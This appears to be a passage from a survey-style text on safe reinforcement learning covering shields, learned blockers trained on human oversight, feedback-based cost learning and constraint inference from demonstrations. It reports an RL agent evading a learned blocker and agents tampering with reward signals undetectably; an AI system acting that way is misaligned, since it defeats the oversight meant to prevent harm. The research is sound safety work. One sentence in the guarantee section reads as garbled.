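The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score, which is consistent with the problems of fixed penalties in constrained policy optimization. On the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for blocked ones.

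These results show that a shield can make learning faster as well as safer, because the agent spends no time on disastrous actions. However, the conditions were favourable. Both grid shields used an exact model of the environment, and the *Seaquest* shield read oxygen and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

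### Shields that accept some risk

A shield of this kind blocks any action that might lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. On slippery ground it may leave the agent with almost nothing to do. A probabilistic shield instead blocks an action when its risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then does everything it can to stay safe:

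> risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and m(s′) is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from s′.

Suppose the agent at the river can take a shortcut to the long bridge along a slippery bank. If it steps onto the bank, it slides onto the unsafe bridge with probability 0.2. With probability 0.8 it keeps its footing and can return to a dry path. The risk of the step is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so the shield blocks it if the threshold is 0.1 but allows it if the threshold is 0.3. If the risk of every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

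In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava with probability 0.1, Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Both shields kept the agent far enough from the edge that it had only a few accidents and earned high rewards early. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

A threshold for each step does not limit the risk of a whole run. If the shortcut has three slippery stretches with a dry exit after each, a threshold of 0.3 permits all three steps, because each has a risk of 0.2. An agent that takes them all ends up on the unsafe bridge with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a power-management problem, where a reward-seeking agent reached a bad state with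 probability 0.479. A shield that checked each step separately was tested with limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. At all three limits, it permitted everything the agent did, so the risk stayed at 0.479.

They also prove that, for any limit on harm strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can make every policy safe without interfering with some policies that are already safe. In rough outline, the proof has a ferry set the agent down at a north or a south landing with equal probability. Each landing has one safe path and one that always leads to harm, and the limit on harm is 0.5. An agent that takes the harmful path from only one landing is within the limit, but an agent that takes it from both causes harm every time. When an agent at the north landing chooses the harmful path, the shield has no record of what it would have done at the south landing. If the shield blocks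 the path, it interferes with a safe policy, and if it permits harmful paths at both landings, it permits a policy that always causes harm.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are always safe and permit as much as they can. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then takes choices from a log of the agent's behaviour and permits each one only if the worst policy under the enlarged shield still meets the limit. In the power-management problem, a version that enlarged the shield while the agent was running brought the risk down to 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062 for the three limits. The result depends on the order of the log, because permitting one risky choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a better one later.

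All these calculations require probabilities for every transition, and the amount of computation becomes large. For the arcade game Pac-Man, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) limited the calculation to 10 steps ahead and still had to analyse many models of about a million states each.

### Learning a set of models from samples

Engineers seldom know the transition probabilities exactly. They can estimate them from data, but a shield that treats an estimate as the truth inherits its errors. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single model with a set of models and proceed in three steps:

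1. Try every action in every state of a simulator many times, and compute a confidence interval for each transition probability.
2. Build a shield that keeps the violation probability below the limit for every model within those intervals.
3. Train the agent with the shield switched on.

The number of samples determines how cautious the shield is. Suppose 20% of the trial steps onto the slippery bank end in a slide. The table gives the standard 95% interval for the true probability of a slide, the same type of interval their method uses.

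| Trial steps | Slides | 95% interval | Permitted at a threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.03 to 0.56 | No |
| 100 | 20 | 0.13 to 0.29 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.19 to 0.21 | Yes |

In a full model the intervals are wider, because the 95% confidence has to hold for all the transitions at once. Even if no trial step ended in a slide, slides might still happen rarely, so the method needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any transition that exists.

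The shield also limits accumulating risk by giving the agent a violation budget for the whole run. Before each action, the agent must divide its remaining budget among the states that might follow. With an exact slide probability of 0.2 and a total budget of 0.3, a first step onto the bank uses 0.2, because a slide always leads to a violation. If the agent keeps its footing, it has at most (0.3 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.125 left. A second slippery step has a risk of 0.2, so the agent can take it with a probability of at most 0.625. This scheme also avoids the ferry problem, because the agent must declare how much risk it would take at each landing before it knows where it will arrive, information that an ordinary shield lacks.

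Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action and set the overall confidence at 95%. The robust shields met the required safety probability in all the tests where they could be built. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. Elsewhere, shields built from few samples kept agents safe, but the agents earned low rewards. As the samples increased, rewards rose towards those earned with a shield built from the exact model. Shields built from the observed frequencies alone often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. Each measurement of safety came from only 15 episodes, which is too few to check a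 95% requirement closely, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the measurements.

The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. For Pac-Man, the researchers left the coins out of the safety model because coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the player. That reduced the model to 4,624 states, but trying a single action 20,000 times in each state would still take more than 92 million samples. The samples also have to include every dangerous action, so they cannot be collected this way on a real robot.

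### Updating the shield during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the separate sampling stage. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The shield improves as the software uses the agent's experience to re-estimate the probability intervals and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if the agent can still keep the chance of a violation over the next 100 steps to 5% or less, even under the worst case within the intervals.

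A cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions, which prevents the agent from gathering the data that would show them to be safe. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. In two of the five test environments, agents that always followed the shield missed better routes. The shield doesn't protect the agent during the random steps, so the method reduces accidents during training but doesn't rule them out.

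The table shows results for the final policies in two environments, averaged over 100 repetitions. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping. In Gravity, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

| Environment | Unsafe episodes, no shield | Unsafe episodes, adaptive shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
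|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 40.1% | 0.0% | 9.57 | 5.12 |
| Gravity | 99.2% | 3.9% | 30.35 | 8.27 |

The shield prevented most of the harm but greatly reduced the reward. In Gravity, an agent whose shield used the exact probabilities earned 19.86 with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, so much of the lost reward there came from uncertainty about the model. The results also depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked. In Crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer had no effect on the final policy, which was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. In Gravity, a 6-step look-ahead left 47.1% of episodes unsafe, while a 200-step look-ahead cut this to 1.5% but reduced the reward to 1.24.

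More caution did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found a mediocre route and gathered most of its data there, which made that route look safer than less familiar ones. Brorholt and colleagues report that the shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route might exist.

### Repairing a rule whose assumptions turn out to be false

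Better probabilities do not help if the rule depends on a false assumption. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no valid action.

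Their system writes assumptions about the environment separately from the rules for the agent, so it can tell which has failed. A monitor compares events with the assumptions, and a violation triggers a repair:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
2. A second program checks whether the agent can still keep to all its rules under the weaker assumptions.
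3. If it cannot, the first program weakens the rules as well, and the system builds a new shield.

In the mine, the repair changed the pumping rule so that the pump no longer has to run at high water when there is methane. The researchers trained agents in mines where the assumption held and then tested them in mines where it failed. An agent with a fixed shield for both original rules had a success rate of 1.00 in training and 0.00 in the test, while one with the adaptive shield had a rate of 1.00 in both. Constrained policy optimization and the Lagrangian method each fell from 1.00 to 0.01.

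The second test used *Seaquest*, where oxygen ran out twice as fast as assumed once it fell to a certain level. Again the fixed shield scored 0.00 and the adaptive one 1.00. This time constrained policy optimization and the Lagrangian method also kept a perfect safety record, but they earned rewards of about 20 and 22, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield.

These success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules, so a flooded mine counts as a success if methane kept the pump off. Letting the pump run in methane whenever the water is high would also have removed the contradiction, and logic alone does not show that an explosion is worse than a flood. Georgescu and colleagues stress that people can read the repaired rules, and somebody probably should review a change like this one before the pump restarts. The system also reacts only after an assumption has failed. It requires a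 finite set of yes-or-no conditions, which suits a valve better than a walking robot, and repairing a large set of rules can be slow.

### What the guarantee covers

A shield's guarantee applies to every policy the agent tries, including the bad ones early in training, but it holds only for the stated rule and only while the environment stays within the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the agent player wins the game used to build the original shields, whatever happens next. Robust shields extend the proof to a wider range of models, and repair lets the system recover from some surprises, but both still require a written rule.

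The car in the first experiments had a rule against hitting walls, and its state consisted of its position and heading. Neither the rule nor the state included pedestrians, so the shield would have let the car drive into one. The *Seaquest* shield likewise managed the submarine's oxygen but did not protect it from enemies.

At the river, a shield given the rule "never be on an unsafe bridge" and a good map can work out that the agent should also keep off the slippery bank. But it relies on the map to identify the unsafe bridge. If the map wrongly marks the short bridge as sound, the shield lets the agent cross every time, unless someone who knows the bridge is unsafe steps in.

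## Atari games with a human overseer: learning what to block from interventions and labels

A person who knows that a bridge is unsafe can stop an agent from crossing it without writing a rule or mapping the river, but this can take a lot of watching because an agent may need tens of millions of steps to learn a task. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used three Atari games to test a way to reduce the watching. A person oversees the agent for a few hours, and then a classifier trained on the person's decisions takes over.

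### From a human overseer to a learned blocker

The agent is supposed to avoid catastrophic actions from the first step of training. Saunders and colleagues define these as actions that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, so nobody has to describe them in advance. Playing badly is allowed. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Human oversight.** For about 4.5 hours, a person watches the game in slow motion and checks each action before it takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the game's reward. The software records every state, proposed action and decision.
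2. **Training the blocker.** A neural network learns from these records to predict which actions the person would block. The experimenters set its threshold low, so that it blocks some harmless actions but should miss no catastrophes.
3. **Automated oversight.** The blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stays on permanently.

The blocker intervenes like a post-shield, but it learns from examples, so there is no proof that it will block every unsafe action.

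| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

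Without an overseer, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame, 50 times the rate with the blocker. The experimenters chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

To test whether the penalty alone was enough, Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking some agents' actions after the human stage. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in a game. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one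 in a billion and 0.3. Attempts at forbidden actions fell to zero only when the experimenters stopped the agent's learning and made it always choose its most probable action.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. It stopped every catastrophe, even for an agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

### How an agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the agent's character. Dying at the right moment makes the character repeat part of the first level, where the agent can earn more points than on the second, so the game's reward favours the catastrophe. The first blocker prevented the agent from dying in the usual way. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others, which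 is probably why the blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without an overseer.

Saunders and colleagues then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for wrong labels and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained blocker reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

A small error rate is a serious problem when an agent makes many attempts. If a blocker misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000 and the agent attempts 10,000, about 10 get through:

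> expected catastrophes = miss rate × attempts = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

If a blocker misses 1 in 1,000 catastrophic actions and the agent attempts 10,000, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. For a 95% chance of stopping all 10,000, the blocker could miss only about 1 in 200,000. It is hard to confirm such a low rate by testing. The human stage in Pong produced 120 labelled catastrophes, and even if the blocker caught all of 120 new ones, that would show with 95% confidence only that its miss rate was below about 2.5%.

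This calculation also assumes that the agent's attempts resemble the blocker's test examples. An agent that earns more by getting past the blocker will repeat whatever worked, so most of the 10,000 attempts could succeed. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because the agent receives it only when the blocker recognises the action as catastrophic.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

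> time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166, so collecting the 120 examples needed took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days, so a safer agent takes longer to supervise. In the exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, and watching them would take at least a year. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their implementation would not scale to harder games.

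Penalties can also keep the overseer from seeing some dangers. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to its first penalties by staying to the left of all the barriers, so it rarely threatened the middle and right ones. The experimenters estimated that collecting enough examples of those threats would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

They suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or something unfamiliar. *UniIntervene++* (2026) shifts more of the work to a second learning agent, which decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to hand back control. This second agent keeps learning alongside the agent it supervises, and a person can still take over as a last resort.

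### Judging imagined behaviour

People can also judge behaviour before it happens. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested this in a simulated arena where an agent collects up to three apples and can fall off the edge. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

1. People explore the arena while trying to stay away from the edge. A neural network learns from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.
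2. The network generates video clips of imagined behaviour. A person rates every moment of each clip by drawing a curve, which rises as the agent nears an apple and is negative close to the edge.
3. A second network learns to predict the ratings. The software searches for imagined behaviour with very high or very low predicted ratings, and the person rates those clips too, which exposes the second network's mistakes.
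4. In the arena itself, the agent imagines 128 sequences of 100 actions, carries out the first half of the one with the best predicted ratings, and then plans again.

Exploration took 160 person-hours and rating took 10. A standard reinforcement learning agent fell at least 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the people exploring caused all the remaining ones by mistake. Its agent typically ate two apples, while the standard agent ate three.

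Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure without any recordings of falls, and the finished agent was about as safe as before. It could still learn to avoid the edge because people had given low ratings to being near it. Some dangers have no such warning zone, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor lets go of it.

### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

A blocker requires a decision about every action. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces RLSF, an algorithm that requires less feedback. An evaluator sees a run divided into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be a single step or the whole run.

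The algorithm gives every step the label of its segment. Many of these labels are wrong, since an unsafe segment may contain hundreds of harmless steps, but harmless steps usually appear in safe segments as well. If a step appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its probability of being safe is:

> p = g / (g + b)

The algorithm assigns a cost of 1 to steps with p below 0.5 and 0 to the rest, and trains the agent with PPO-Lagrangian. Suppose the agent walks the path to the short bridge 40 times, crossing the bridge in 30 runs and turning back in 10. The path gets p = 10/40 = 0.25, so the algorithm treats it as unsafe even though the path itself is safe.

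With correct labels and enough data, the only errors are safe steps marked as unsafe. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1, and a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. These errors make the agent too cautious, and the caution may persist because the agent avoids the places where new labels would correct them.

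To reduce labelling work, the algorithm requests labels only for runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. It still needed about 650 to 7,900 labelled runs per task. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the agents came within about 80% of the best PPO-Lagrangian run that was given the true cost. The tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, because the robot touched the obstacles too briefly for longer segments to be informative.

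Chirra and colleagues also trained the Doggo robot with a cost learned from the Point robot. In the goal task, it achieved a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37, compared with 1.45 and 41 when trained with the true cost. This partly supports the conjecture of Ray and colleagues that learned costs transfer, although here the robot changed and the task stayed the same. A script generated all the labels in these experiments, and the algorithm was given the budget.

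### Constraints that depend on history

RLSF gives a step the same cost regardless of what came before it, but sometimes the danger depends on earlier steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) gives the example of a car that may spend at most 15% of any 20 steps outside a safe zone. Three steps outside are acceptable, but a fourth within the same 20 breaks the constraint, even though it may look exactly like the others.

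A trained recurrent neural network reads a run step by step and keeps a numerical summary of what has happened so far. At each step, it uses the summary, state and action to estimate the probability that the step is safe. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole run is safe. The policy also receives the summary, so the car can drive more carefully after three steps outside the zone.

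On the main tasks, the network classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly, and the agents reached the target of 90% safe runs. In three tasks, agents whose policy could not use the summary did worse. But training the network took about 400,000 runs per task, labelled by a script. All of them were recorded while an agent learned without constraints, so the unsafe behaviour had already happened by the time the network was trained.

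### Finding the steps that made a run unsafe

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) develops this idea into a method that needs far fewer labels and doesn't require the cost or its limit to be specified. Someone only has to label whether a run, or the part of it up to some point, is still acceptable. The main assumption is that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

The hard part is credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the verdict. Let qₜ be the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable after step t. A recurrent network outputs a factor fₜ between 0 and 1 for each step, and the prediction is the product of the factors so far:

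> qₜ = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₜ

A factor near 1 means that the step did little additional damage, and a factor near 0 means that it probably caused the violation. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels. Steps that often appear in acceptable runs must have factors near 1, or the predictions for those runs would be too low, so the low factors go to steps that appear mainly in rejected runs. Labels partway through a run help locate the violation more precisely. If a run is acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened between those steps.

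The method then turns each factor into a cost, −ln fₜ. Here is how it might divide the blame for a rejected run at the river:

| Step | Factor | Still acceptable afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along the bank | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Turn towards the short bridge | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Step onto the short bridge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Reach the far side | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The designer chooses what share of runs should be acceptable. The main experiments use 90%, which gives a budget of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The problem is now an ordinary CMDP, which PPO-Lagrangian can solve.

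Replacing the product with a sum of logarithms makes the constraint stricter. Suppose the predicted probability is 1 for 95% of a policy's runs and 0.01 for the rest. The average prediction is about 0.95, which meets the 90% target, but the average cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, which is over budget. If the predictions are accurate, any policy within the budget meets the target, but the budget also rules out some policies that meet the target.

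The method has people label the runs for which its estimate of the total cost is most uncertain. Low and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. They compared it with a simpler method that learned a separate cost and limit from the same kind of labels.

| Method | Information about the constraint | Tasks with average final cost within 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | True cost and limit | 7 of 12 |
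| RLSF | Labels and the limit | 7 of 8 |
| Simpler method | Labels only | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Labels only | 12 of 12 |

PPO-Lagrangian had access to the true cost but did worse than TraCeS, probably because it tends to oscillate around the limit, while TraCeS is more cautious. This caution often reduced reward. On a four-legged running robot, for example, TraCeS earned a reward of 2,885, compared with 3,313 for PPO-Lagrangian.

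The inferred costs usually peaked near the step at which the true total passed 25, so the timing of the credit assignment was roughly right. With only 1,000 labelled runs per task, the average cost stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks, but the reward was usually lower.

The labelling took more work than these counts show. On eight of the tasks, each labelled run had a label every 20 steps, or 25 to 50 labels per run, and the network had trained on labelled recordings beforehand. With 5,000 runs and only one label at the end of each, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, reaching 51 on one of them. With 1,000 runs, making 5% of the labels wrong raised a hopping robot's average cost from 18 to 34.

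In the only test with a human evaluator, a simulated robot had to stay upright for 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs, it succeeded in 67% of test runs with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simpler method. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the ranking is tentative.

### Dangers that people miss or see too late

A person can only block a danger they recognise in time. Saunders and colleagues accept that this rules out inherently fast tasks, and slowing down a simulation may make learning impractically slow.

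Rahtz and colleagues' evaluators spent about 90 seconds rating a clip that lasted less than a second in the game. There are reasonable ways to handle this delay. Saunders and colleagues suggest that software could hold back any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar until a person has reviewed it. This works if waiting is safe, as it often is for a program that sends messages, but a car on a motorway cannot stop and wait.

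Some dangers are easier to recognise in hindsight. An evaluator who sees a run end badly can reject it without knowing which step was the mistake, and TraCeS can then try to identify that step. But this works only where such failures can be tolerated. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their agents break the constraint during training, and suggest collecting labels in simulation or from failures after deployment.

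None of this helps with harm that people fail to recognise even afterwards. In a second version of the apple arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal. The standard agent learned to move the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples, while ReQueST's agent collected apples because its evaluators knew that touching the blocks was wrong. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot detect. A blocker trained on those people's decisions would not stop such tampering either.

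## People walking around an obstacle: inferring constraints by maximum likelihood

Interventions and labels require someone to watch the agent, but people also leave evidence of a constraint when they follow it in their everyday activities. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking across a floor with an obstacle on it. Their program used a model of how people cross the floor when it is empty to infer the obstacle from the recorded paths. Researchers call this constraint inference. When it starts from demonstrations, usually with a known reward, they call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

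### The better path that nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives the basic argument. Suppose a demonstrator knows all the rules and takes the highest-return path that satisfies them. Any physically possible path with a higher return must break a rule, or the demonstrator would have taken it. If that path breaks none of the rules already in the program, it must break a missing one.

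The program starts from a demonstration and samples random variations that are physically possible and earn more reward. It then looks for a set of forbidden map cells that no demonstration enters but every better path does.

A long unsafe path is weak evidence about which cell is forbidden, since it could be any cell on the path. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short stretches of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If the changed path is better than the demonstration and differs from it in only one cell, that cell must be forbidden.

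On a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) forbidden sets were possible before any demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Possible sets, using only the safe paths | Possible sets, using better paths too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not separate the last three sets, which differ in two cells, because no start and goal have a shorter path that passes through only one of those cells. Chou and colleagues prove more generally that the method can establish that a state is forbidden only if it lies within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. Any path to the interior has to cross the edge, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why nobody took that path.

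This inference is less reliable when people don't take the best path. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its length or effort was below 90% of the human driver's. They lowered the probability that a path was unsafe from 1 at 90% to 0 at 100%. The recovered constraint was less accurate than in any of their other experiments.

Scobee and Sastry object that this method finds many possible constraints but has no principled way to rank them. They instead rank constraints by how probable each one makes the demonstrations.

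### From returns to probabilities

This requires a model of people who usually, but not always, choose well. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues had developed in 2008 for learning rewards. In this model, the probability of a run is:

> P(run) = e^(β × return) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(β × return) over all possible runs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how consistently the person pursues reward. At β = 0 all runs are equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward, which is equivalent to setting β to 1.

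A constraint C makes some runs impossible and removes their terms from the sum. If Z(C) is the smaller sum, every run that remains allowed has probability e^return / Z(C), which is at least as high as before. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the whole set is:

> P(demonstrations | C) = e^(sum of their returns) / Z(C)ᴺ

This holds if every demonstration obeys C. If one breaks it, the probability is 0. The returns in the numerator are already known, so the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). The sum of the terms C removes from Z is proportional to the probability that someone unaware of C would have broken it. Scobee and Sastry therefore choose the constraint that such a person would be most likely to break, among those that no demonstration breaks. They assume that all candidate constraints are equally likely beforehand.

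At the river, the short bridge has a return of 6 and the long bridge a return of 2. Without a constraint, Z = e⁶ + e² ≈ 403.4 + 7.4 = 410.8, so the model gives the long bridge a probability of 7.4/410.8, or about 0.018. The natural logarithm of 0.018 is about −4, so ten recordings of people on the long bridge have a log-likelihood of about −40. Forbidding the short bridge leaves only e² in Z, so the long bridge has probability 1 and the log-likelihood rises to 0.

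The strength of this evidence depends on β. If the locals cared much less about reward (β = 0.1), the unconstrained model would give the long bridge a probability of 0.40. The log-likelihood of the ten recordings would then be only about −9, so adding the constraint would improve the fit less.

### Why the search needs a limit

Forbidding something that no demonstration contains never increases Z(C), so it never lowers the likelihood. An unrestricted search therefore ends up forbidding every state-action pair that nobody demonstrated. At the river, this would include every patch of grass the locals happened not to step on.

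One remedy is to choose from a library of plausible constraints, which somebody has to compile. Another is to penalise large constraints, but the number of combinations doubles with every state, action or feature that might be forbidden. Scobee and Sastry instead build up the constraint one piece at a time. Each piece forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as wet ground. Their greedy algorithm repeats four steps:

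1. Compute how the model person would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that a run contains it at least once.
3. Discard the candidates that occur in a demonstration, and pick the most probable of the rest.
4. Add it if this brings the predicted behaviour closer to the recordings by more than a set threshold. Otherwise stop.

Forbidding a state also forbids any action that is certain to lead into it.

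Finding the best combination of pieces is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which nobody knows a fast general solution. The greedy algorithm comes with a guarantee, however. After i pieces, it has removed at least this fraction of the probability that the best i pieces would remove:

> 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

The fraction is 75% for two pieces and about 70% for three, and it never drops below 63%. This guarantee applies only to the optimisation, so a set of constraints can remove nearly as much probability as possible and still forbid something harmless.

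Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the mismatch between recordings and predictions. If every recording shows the same run, the divergence is −ln P(run). Suppose the river also has a ford that takes 14 steps to cross, for a return of 10 − 14 = −4, and all ten locals still use the long bridge.

| Forbidden | Predicted probability of the long bridge | KL divergence |
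|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Short bridge | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Short bridge and ford | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids the short bridge and then stops. The recordings contain almost no information about the ford, because hardly anyone would choose such a slow route even if it were safe.

A ford that takes only 8 steps is more of a problem because it is as good as the long bridge. Once the short bridge is forbidden, the model predicts that half the locals will use the ford. If no recording shows anyone using it, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, and the algorithm forbids the ford too, whether or not it is safe. When both routes are safe and people choose between them at random, two recordings show the same route half the time, while ten all show the same route only once in 512 times.

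The KL divergence does not reflect this difference, because it depends on the proportions in the recordings, not their number. Scobee and Sastry chose it for that property, since the probability of a whole data set changes with its size even if each recording is equally probable. But a fixed threshold then offers little protection against coincidences in a small sample.

### A grid and a real floor

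Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9×9 grid, where an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving at each step to one of the eight neighbouring cells. The reward is the negative of the distance travelled. Some cells produce a "green" or "blue" feature, and the true constraints forbid a feature, some actions and some states.

From 100 demonstrations, with a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected a feature, an action and states that were all truly forbidden. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right has almost no reason to make that move, so its absence from the recordings was no surprise to the model. (An agent with a goal in the top-left corner would have every reason to make it.)

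They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, with ten random samples for each setting. The share of inferred constraints that were false fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the recordings closely but many of the inferred constraints were false, so a good fit to the demonstrations is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

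In the walking experiment, the researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. They obtained the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the floor without the obstacle, so they did not have to guess how much people mind a longer walk. The 16 volunteers then walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal with the obstacle in place, and the algorithm searched only for forbidden cells.

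The method found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, but the cells it marked made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free cells as constraints. Lowering the threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more free cells.

These errors hardly matter for predicting where the next volunteer will walk, but they matter more to a robot that uses the map for a different task. A falsely marked cell could block the robot's best route, and an unmarked part of the obstacle might lie in its path if it starts somewhere else. The experiment used one obstacle and one pair of endpoints, so it did not measure either effect.

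### When the reward is unknown

Few settings have recordings from before the constraint existed that a program could use to learn the reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) learn the reward and the constraint together from recordings of people with different goals. They assume that everyone cares about the same known features of the terrain, but that groups weigh them differently. The software estimates which group each recording belongs to, adjusts each group's weights, and then adds forbidden cells greedily, with a stopping rule like Scobee and Sastry's. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

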